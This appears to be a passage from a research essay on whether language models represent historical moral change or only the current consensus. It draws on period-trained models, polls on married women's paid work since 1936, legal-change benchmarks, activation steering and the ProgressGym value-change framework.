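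A researcher calculating how much weight a current model gives to the present should therefore not use talkie's rating as the period norm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people today rate a married woman's paid job at +2, the public of the 1930s rated it at +1, and talkie rates it at −1. A current model that judged entirely by the 1930s norm would answer +1, so its true weight on the present would be 0. With talkie's rating as the period norm, the estimated weight would be (1 + 1) / (2 + 1), or about 0.67, and the model would look mostly presentist.

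Talkie is more useful for finding out where a current model's norms come from. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation. Yakura and colleagues recommend the twin as a closer comparison for future experiments with people, and researchers could also test it on the twelve moral items. Neither talkie's base model nor the twin has been post-trained, so any difference between their verdicts would have to come from the training text, though the texts differ in scanning errors and subject matter as well as norms. If the twin's verdicts differed from talkie's on the same ten items as GPT-5.5's, recent text alone would be enough to produce the present-day verdicts. If they matched talkie's on most of those items, GPT-5.5's post-training or greater size would be the likelier explanation.

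## Does a model represent moral change or only the current consensus?

A language model that condemns a Virginia planter of 1780 for holding slaves may have learned only that people now think slavery was wrong. A model that excuses him may have learned a good deal about what planters, Quakers and enslaved people each thought at the time, or it may apply "he was a man of his time" to anyone from the distant past. A researcher therefore needs more than a model's verdicts to find out what it has learned about moral change.

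Comparing models trained on text from different periods also doesn't show whether a model represents moral change. Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of twelve moral questions, but each may have learned only the prevailing view in its own training text. Comparing the two would then reveal a change that neither model represents.

### Four things a model might have learned

The simplest possibility is that a model has learned only the current consensus. It treats slavery as wrong and lending at interest as acceptable, without linking either view to a period. It gives the same verdict whatever year the question names, so its weight on present norms is 1 on every divergent item. It should also misreport past opinion. If a user asks what most planters thought of slavery, it will probably describe them as troubled by it, because it has learned no other view to attribute to them.

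Another model might represent only the current consensus and have learned to add a stock excuse about the times when asked about people long dead. Its verdicts should be softer on anything old and bad, even a control item such as killing a guest for money, but should not be harsher on a reversed item such as the medieval moneylender. Its answers should also excuse a slaveholder of 1860 in much the same words as one of 1780, although people had argued about slavery for eighty more years by then.

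A model with a dated record can report who held which norm and when, for example that many planters accepted slavery in 1780 and that the Portsmouth petitioners did not. These reports do not predict the model's own verdicts. A historian who has read every surviving planter's letter can still condemn slaveholding without reservation, and so can a model. The weight on present norms measures which norms a model applies, so a weight of 1 is compatible with both complete ignorance of the past and excellent knowledge of it.

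Finally, a model might represent why norms changed. It could then answer questions that no record covers, such as how opinion in Virginia would have developed if slaveholding had stopped being profitable there. Abolition is a poor test of this, since historians have published many explanations that a model could repeat. A better test would describe an unfamiliar society up to a certain year and ask which groups changed their minds next, and why. The researcher would need to know the answer and have reason to think it was not in the model's training data.

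A model may well have learned how American opinion on slavery changed over time, but only the current consensus on moneylending. So it makes more sense to ask what a model has learned about a particular topic than to classify the whole model.

### Married women's jobs, 1936 to 1998

American pollsters asked nearly the same question about married women's work for more than sixty years, so their results can be used to predict how a model that represents moral change should answer, and how one that represents only the current consensus should. In 1936 Gallup asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money "if she has a husband capable of supporting her". Only 18% approved and 72% disapproved. By 1969, 55% approved and 40% disapproved. Gallup's *A Sea Change in Support for Working Women* reports that when the National Opinion Research Center repeated the question in 1998, 81% approved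 and 18% disapproved. The polling firm YouGov found 88% approval in October 2025.

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether such a woman did anything wrong by taking a job, then asks what share of Americans approved in each of three years. The 30% in the table is an invented example of the answer a model might give if it knew only that attitudes used to be more traditional.

| What the model has learned | Its own verdict | 1936 | 1969 | 1998 |
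|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current consensus only | Not wrong, whatever the year | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Consensus plus a stock excuse | Not wrong, with a remark about the times | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| A dated record | Could be either | 18% | 55% | 81% |
| An account of why opinion changed | Could be either | Low | Around half | High |
| *Actual poll result* | | *18%* | *55%* | *81%* |

Testing a single year would be misleading. For 1936, the model with a stock excuse is off by only 12 points, so a researcher might credit it with knowledge of the period, but for 1998 it is off by 51. The model that has only the current consensus is off by just 7 points for 1998. Testing the middle year shows that both are wrong, with errors of 25 and 33 points. A model that represents why opinion moved may be less exact than one with a dated record, because someone can understand the reasons for a change without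 remembering the percentages.

The verdicts are also informative because this item is reversed. Few people today think the woman needs an excuse, and if anyone does, it is the 72% who disapproved of her. A model that says she shouldn't be judged by modern standards is therefore using the phrase by rote.

A more complex formula could do better than a flat 30%. A model might have learned that Americans gradually became more willing to see women in public life, and estimate support from the date alone. Polls on different questions from the same year would reveal this. In 1937, according to Gallup, 66% of Americans wanted women to be able to serve on juries, but only 33% said they would vote for a qualified woman for president. A model that relied on the general trend would probably give low figures for both. Age is another useful check. In 1969, Americans in their twenties were more supportive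 of working wives than older people were, but in YouGov's 2025 poll 94% of people over 64 approved, compared with 85% of those under 30. A model that assumes the young are always more liberal will predict the reverse of the 2025 result. YouGov surveyed only 1,119 people, so the exact size of that gap is uncertain.

The polls are less precise than the table suggests. Our World in Data's *What percentage of the US public approves of working wives?* (2017) notes that the wording varied slightly between surveys before 1970, and PBS's *Women at Work* quotes a shorter version of the 1936 question than Gallup does. A 1993 poll found 86% approval, five points more than the 1998 one, and the difference may well come from the pollsters' methods. YouGov's article says that support has "fallen slightly" since 1993, although its own figures rise from 86% to 88%. A model that learned from that sentence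 would get the direction of change wrong. Estimates within about ten points of the polls would be reasonable to accept.

These percentages also appear on popular web pages, so a model could reproduce them even if it has learned little else about the period. The researcher should add less familiar questions. In 1946, for example, a Roper poll for *Fortune* found that nearly three-quarters of Americans would rather see a business lay off an efficient married woman than a less efficient married man.

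To test whether a model can explain the change, a researcher has to ask it for reasons and then for a prediction that follows from them. George Gallup suggested that the Depression may have lowered approval of wives working in 1936, because they would have been competing with men for scarce jobs. If he was right, disapproval should have been strongest where unemployment was worst, and a model that can explain the change should predict this. In 1969, some people who approved said that a woman had a right to work, but others said that a job helped with the family's bills or kept a woman busy. Gallup also reports that some opponents blamed working mothers for juvenile delinquency. The increase in approval from 18% to 55% therefore doesn't measure a change in moral principle alone.

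### What surveys over time have shown

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* comes closest to this kind of test. It compares four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with the World Values Survey on ten indicators in 40 countries. The survey suits this purpose because most of its questions have stayed consistent over seven rounds since 1981, as *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) points out. The comparison distinguishes "snapshot alignment", whether a model places a country correctly at a recent date, from "change alignment", whether it gets the direction, speed and reversals of change right.

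Two parts of the design would help to distinguish the four kinds of model. The first is to leave the year out of the question and find which survey round the answers most resemble. If a model has learned only the current consensus, its answers should most resemble the latest round covered by its training data. The second is to look at countries where opinion reversed. A model with a dated record should reproduce the reversal, while one that has learned only a trend will continue in the old direction. The models did well on differences between places and poorly on changes over time, which suggests that their dated records are patchy. But the study used only the last four rounds, which cover about two decades, and norms usually change much less in that time than American opinion on working wives did between 1936 and 1998.

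When a system that includes a language model predicts past opinion well, its information about the past may come from other data. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, estimated how Americans would have answered General Social Survey questions in years when those questions were not included, such as whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry. Their estimates matched answers they had held back and polls by other organisations. However, the language model in their system receives only the wording of the question. The system learns the effect of the year separately, from the survey's own data, so its success shows that surveys contain a dated record of opinion, not that the language model does. The system did only modestly well on questions the survey had never included, a task closer to what a model that represents moral change would have to do.

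### Following a rule after it changes

Laws change on known dates, so researchers can test more exactly whether a model adjusts its judgement when a norm changes. In *LawShift*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five systems that predict the outcome of legal cases. They split articles of law into components, such as who the law covers, which act it forbids, the conditions that apply, and the sentence. They then revised the components in 31 ways, for example by widening the scope or removing a condition.

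New laws often have no court decisions to test predictions against, so Han and colleagues worked out how each revision should affect the outcome. If a revision removes the only condition that a defendant's conduct failed to meet, an acquittal should become a conviction. If it changes something irrelevant to the case, the outcome should stay the same. The systems were reliable when the outcome should stay the same but struggled when it should change. Large language models adapted better than the other systems only when the revision altered the defendant's sentence. All the systems did better when a change was stated explicitly than when it was implied, which leads Han and colleagues to suspect that the systems were matching keywords.

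A system that knew only one set of norms would show the same pattern, since it would be right whenever its usual answer happened to be correct. But *LawShift* tests whether systems can move from a familiar rule to a revised one, whereas judging or describing the planter's case by the norms of 1780 requires going back to a rule that has lapsed.

In *CALRK-Bench*, Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026) tested movement in that direction with Korean law. They gave models a summary of a real judgement and a description of a later legal change, such as a ruling that a statute was unconstitutional. The model had to choose which of four combinations of offence and trial dates would allow a court to reach the same conclusion. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was right 60% of the time when the new norm governed the case but 5% of the time when the old norm did, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

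Part of the gap comes from the difficulty of the questions, so it is weaker evidence of presentism than it looks. Jung and colleagues point out that cases under the new norm are relatively simple, while cases under the old norm may require the model to consider both dates. For instance, if someone acted before a constitutional ruling and stood trial after it, the court might dismiss the case instead of convicting or acquitting. More reasoning greatly improved GPT-5's accuracy, to 49% under the old norm and 77% under the new one. Gemini 3 Flash, with only a little reasoning, reached 72% and 82%. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better. The questions described the legal change, so the models' mistakes do not show that they lacked a record of it.

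In a second task in *CALRK-Bench*, models had to identify why judgements had changed. The possible causes were a shift in society's values, a change to the text of the law, a higher court's new interpretation, and a change in economic or technological facts. With the same small amount of reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 71% of the time and GPT-5 55%. Some weaker models did no better than chance.

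The errors matter more here than the averages, because each model tended to favor one explanation whatever the case. Gemini tended to choose changed values, and GPT-5 changed facts. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 identified 94% of the changes that were due to new facts, but only 23% of those due to new values. Models can evidently repeat the same explanation across cases, as they can with excuses. If GPT-5 were tested only on changes with an economic cause, it would seem to understand legal change very well. Any test of moral change should therefore include cases with different causes, such as a norm that collapsed after a religious revival and one that faded as people grew richer.

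Even a perfect score on these tests would not show whether a model represents moral change. A model can learn the date of Virginia's manumission law, but planters' opinions didn't change on any particular day, and no official text records them.

### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

Models can keep their own moral judgments separate from their beliefs about what other people do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime. The crimes ranged from minor to critical, and the culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. For each case, the models answered separate prompts about whether it was right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

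When asked what is right, the models nearly always favoured reporting, with median rates above 90%. When asked what people would do, they predicted reporting much less often, and the rates fell as the relationship grew closer. In one case, where the witness's best friend was breaking into a house, OpenAI's o3-mini said that reporting him was right because friendship shouldn't outweigh justice. But it predicted that people would not report him, out of loyalty. When asked what they would do themselves, the models gave answers close to what they called right.

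So these models had learned something about human loyalty that their own verdicts barely reflected. A model may likewise condemn the planter by present norms despite having learned a good deal about what his neighbours thought, and someone who saw only the condemnation would underestimate how much it had learned. Chronologic provides some support for this, since GPT-5.4's answers got worse when Underwood and colleagues shuffled the descriptions of the historical speakers.

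The crimes in the experiment had no dates, though, and people don't always do what they think is right. Most people might fail to report a friend yet believe they should. Patrick Henry kept people enslaved while calling slavery abominable, so a model that inferred Virginians' norms from their conduct would misstate his view. A historical version of the experiment would need four questions: whether the act was wrong, what a named group thought of it at the time, what members of that group usually did, and what the model would have done.

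### Looking for the date inside a model

Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity. A model represents text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and a difference in meaning often corresponds to a consistent direction among these vectors. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) found such a direction for moral approval in BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers turned questions such as "Should I lie?" into vectors and calculated the direction along which the vectors varied most. This direction accounted for about 26% of the variation, and an action's position along it correlated with people's opinions of the action.

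Schramowski and colleagues warn that BERT may mainly reflect English-speaking cultures of the twenty-first century. A single undated scale from bad to good is roughly what a model would have if it represented only the current consensus. But none of their questions mentioned a date, so their method could not have detected moral views from different periods even if BERT represented them.

More recent work divides morality more finely. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models using a psychological theory that distinguishes care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They found a direction for each in the following way:

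v = (average activity for scenarios about care) − (average activity for other scenarios)

They then added a multiple of v to the model's activity while it was answering:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's original activity, h′ is the altered activity, and α sets the strength of the change. Adding these directions shifted the models' moral answers in predictable ways, which is better evidence that the models use the directions than a correlation would be. The directions existed before post-training, which altered some of them.

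Nobody labelled the scenarios by period, but the method would allow it. A researcher could write pairs of sentences that differ only in the year, such as "In 1936 a married woman took a paid job" and the same sentence with 2025, and subtract the model's average activity on the 2025 sentences from its average on the 1936 ones. She could then add this difference to the model's activity while it answers an undated question about what most Americans think. If the model represents what people approved of in each period, its estimate of approval for the working wife should fall and its estimate for hitting a disobedient child should probably rise, while its estimate for murder stays near zero. If it has only learned to excuse the past in general, its own verdicts on everything bad, including murder, should become milder. If it represents only the current consensus, its prose might become old-fashioned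 while its opinions stay the same.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words, in 14 models. On 400 everyday moral scenarios, removing the heads that changed moral answers eliminated 37 to 39% of the difference between a model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable acts, while removing ten random heads eliminated 1 to 3%. But the heads that changed moral answers were just as important for other kinds of normative judgement. So a period direction that changes moral verdicts might be making the model more severe or more lenient about everything, and the experiment would need to include non-moral questions to check for this.

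The other reason is that a model can represent something without relying on it much. Researchers could read the category of a judgement, such as moral, from the models' internal activity, but removing that information weakened moral verdicts by only a few per cent. Likewise, being able to read "1936" from a model's activity doesn't show that the date affects what the model says about married women.

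### ProgressGym's nine centuries

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sought training methods that would let models learn from history how moral values change. They worried that models trained on present preferences would reinforce their users' present moral mistakes, a danger they call value lock-in.

ProgressGym uses 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022, nearly all of it in English, to train 18 historical models, one small and one large for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Each is a version of Meta's Llama 3 trained further on text from one century and then on conversations chosen to be free of dates and moral preferences. Unlike talkie, even the thirteenth-century model started from weights trained on modern text, so some of its moral views may be modern too.

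To compare the models' values, Qiu and colleagues asked them 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, principles and views of the world, and summarised each model's answers as 19 numbers. A model under test then faces three tasks in which each step lasts a century. In Follow, it sees evidence of each century's preferences and must match that century's values. In Predict, it sees the same kind of evidence but scores more for resembling the values of later centuries. In Coevolve, the historical model standing in for humanity also learns from the tested model's answers, so influence runs both ways, and the score depends on where humanity's values end up.

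The researchers compared methods that only adapt to each century with methods that continue the recent trend. The poll figures on married women show how continuing a trend can mislead. Approval rose 37 points between 1936 and 1969, or about 1.12 points a year. A straight line from those years predicts 87.5% for 1998, not far above the actual 81%, but about 118% for 2025. A forecaster would need to know roughly why opinion was changing, or at least where it had to level off.

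ProgressGym's results were also mixed. When both used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training models on preferences, the best trend-continuing method scored 29.5 on Predict and the best simple method scored 23.3. With direct preference optimisation, another common technique, the simple method scored slightly higher, 31.7 to 31.3. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They also found that their historical models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent, so a method could do well on the tasks without learning much about real moral change.

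Later projects have partly addressed this weakness. Period-trained models such as talkie and TypewriterLM don't start from a modern model. A series of them with different cutoff dates, like the one by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, could replace the adapted versions of Llama 3, although it would cover far less than nine centuries. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* compares models with people's survey answers, which are a firmer standard than another model's values but exist only for recent decades.

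### Is later better?

Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as "strictly value-neutral", with no prior assumptions about the direction of moral progress. It is true that they didn't write a list of good values and reward models for reaching it. But the scoring of Predict and Coevolve assumes that later values are better. In simplified form, the score for each step is:

score = Σₘ max(similarity to century k, for all k ≥ m)

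The score is the sum, over every century, of the model's highest similarity to that century or any later one. Suppose there are only three centuries, and a model's similarity is 1 to one of them and 0 to the others. It scores 1 if it matches the earliest, 2 if it matches the middle one and 3 if it matches the latest. Qiu and colleagues call this a measure of progress, "as opposed to backwardness".

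Butterfield would have called this Whig history. Values can get worse, and the score would count the decline as progress for as long as it lasted. By Acton's dating, the demand for religious uniformity had not yet prevailed in the eleventh century. If ProgressGym's texts began then and ended with the Inquisition, a model trained on the eleventh-century texts would score well by learning to approve of burning heretics.

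The formula partly addresses this objection. A model that matches the final century, the twenty-first, gets full credit whatever happened in between, so a period of persecution followed by toleration would not permanently lower the score. But this measures every other century against the twenty-first. If people today are badly wrong about something, a model that shares the mistake will get full credit for it, even though ProgressGym was built to find such mistakes.

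Qiu and colleagues also cite the abolition of slavery and the end of inhumane punishments as examples of progress, along with quantitative studies that find improvement over time. These examples are convincing for reasons other than their dates. People call abolition progress because they think slavery was wrong, and they would still think so if it had returned in 1900. A Temporal Moral Relativist, who judges each era by its own dominant standards, couldn't call abolition progress in this sense.

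A stronger reply is that a model fixed at today's values isn't neutral either, because it favours one century and may hold back people who would otherwise have changed their minds. This is a good reason to want models that can respond to moral arguments and changing opinion. It is a weaker reason to reward them for moving towards whatever values come next, because a forecast that people will accept something doesn't show that they ought to. Qiu and colleagues mention another approach, in which AI systems would help with moral philosophy, but ProgressGym does not test it.

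Researchers can use much of ProgressGym to test whether a model represents moral change without settling this dispute. The Follow task already measures accuracy, and Predict could too if it scored a model's forecast of the next century only against that century. A model could then get full marks for correctly predicting that a society would become crueller, and researchers could ask it separately whether it thought the change was an improvement.
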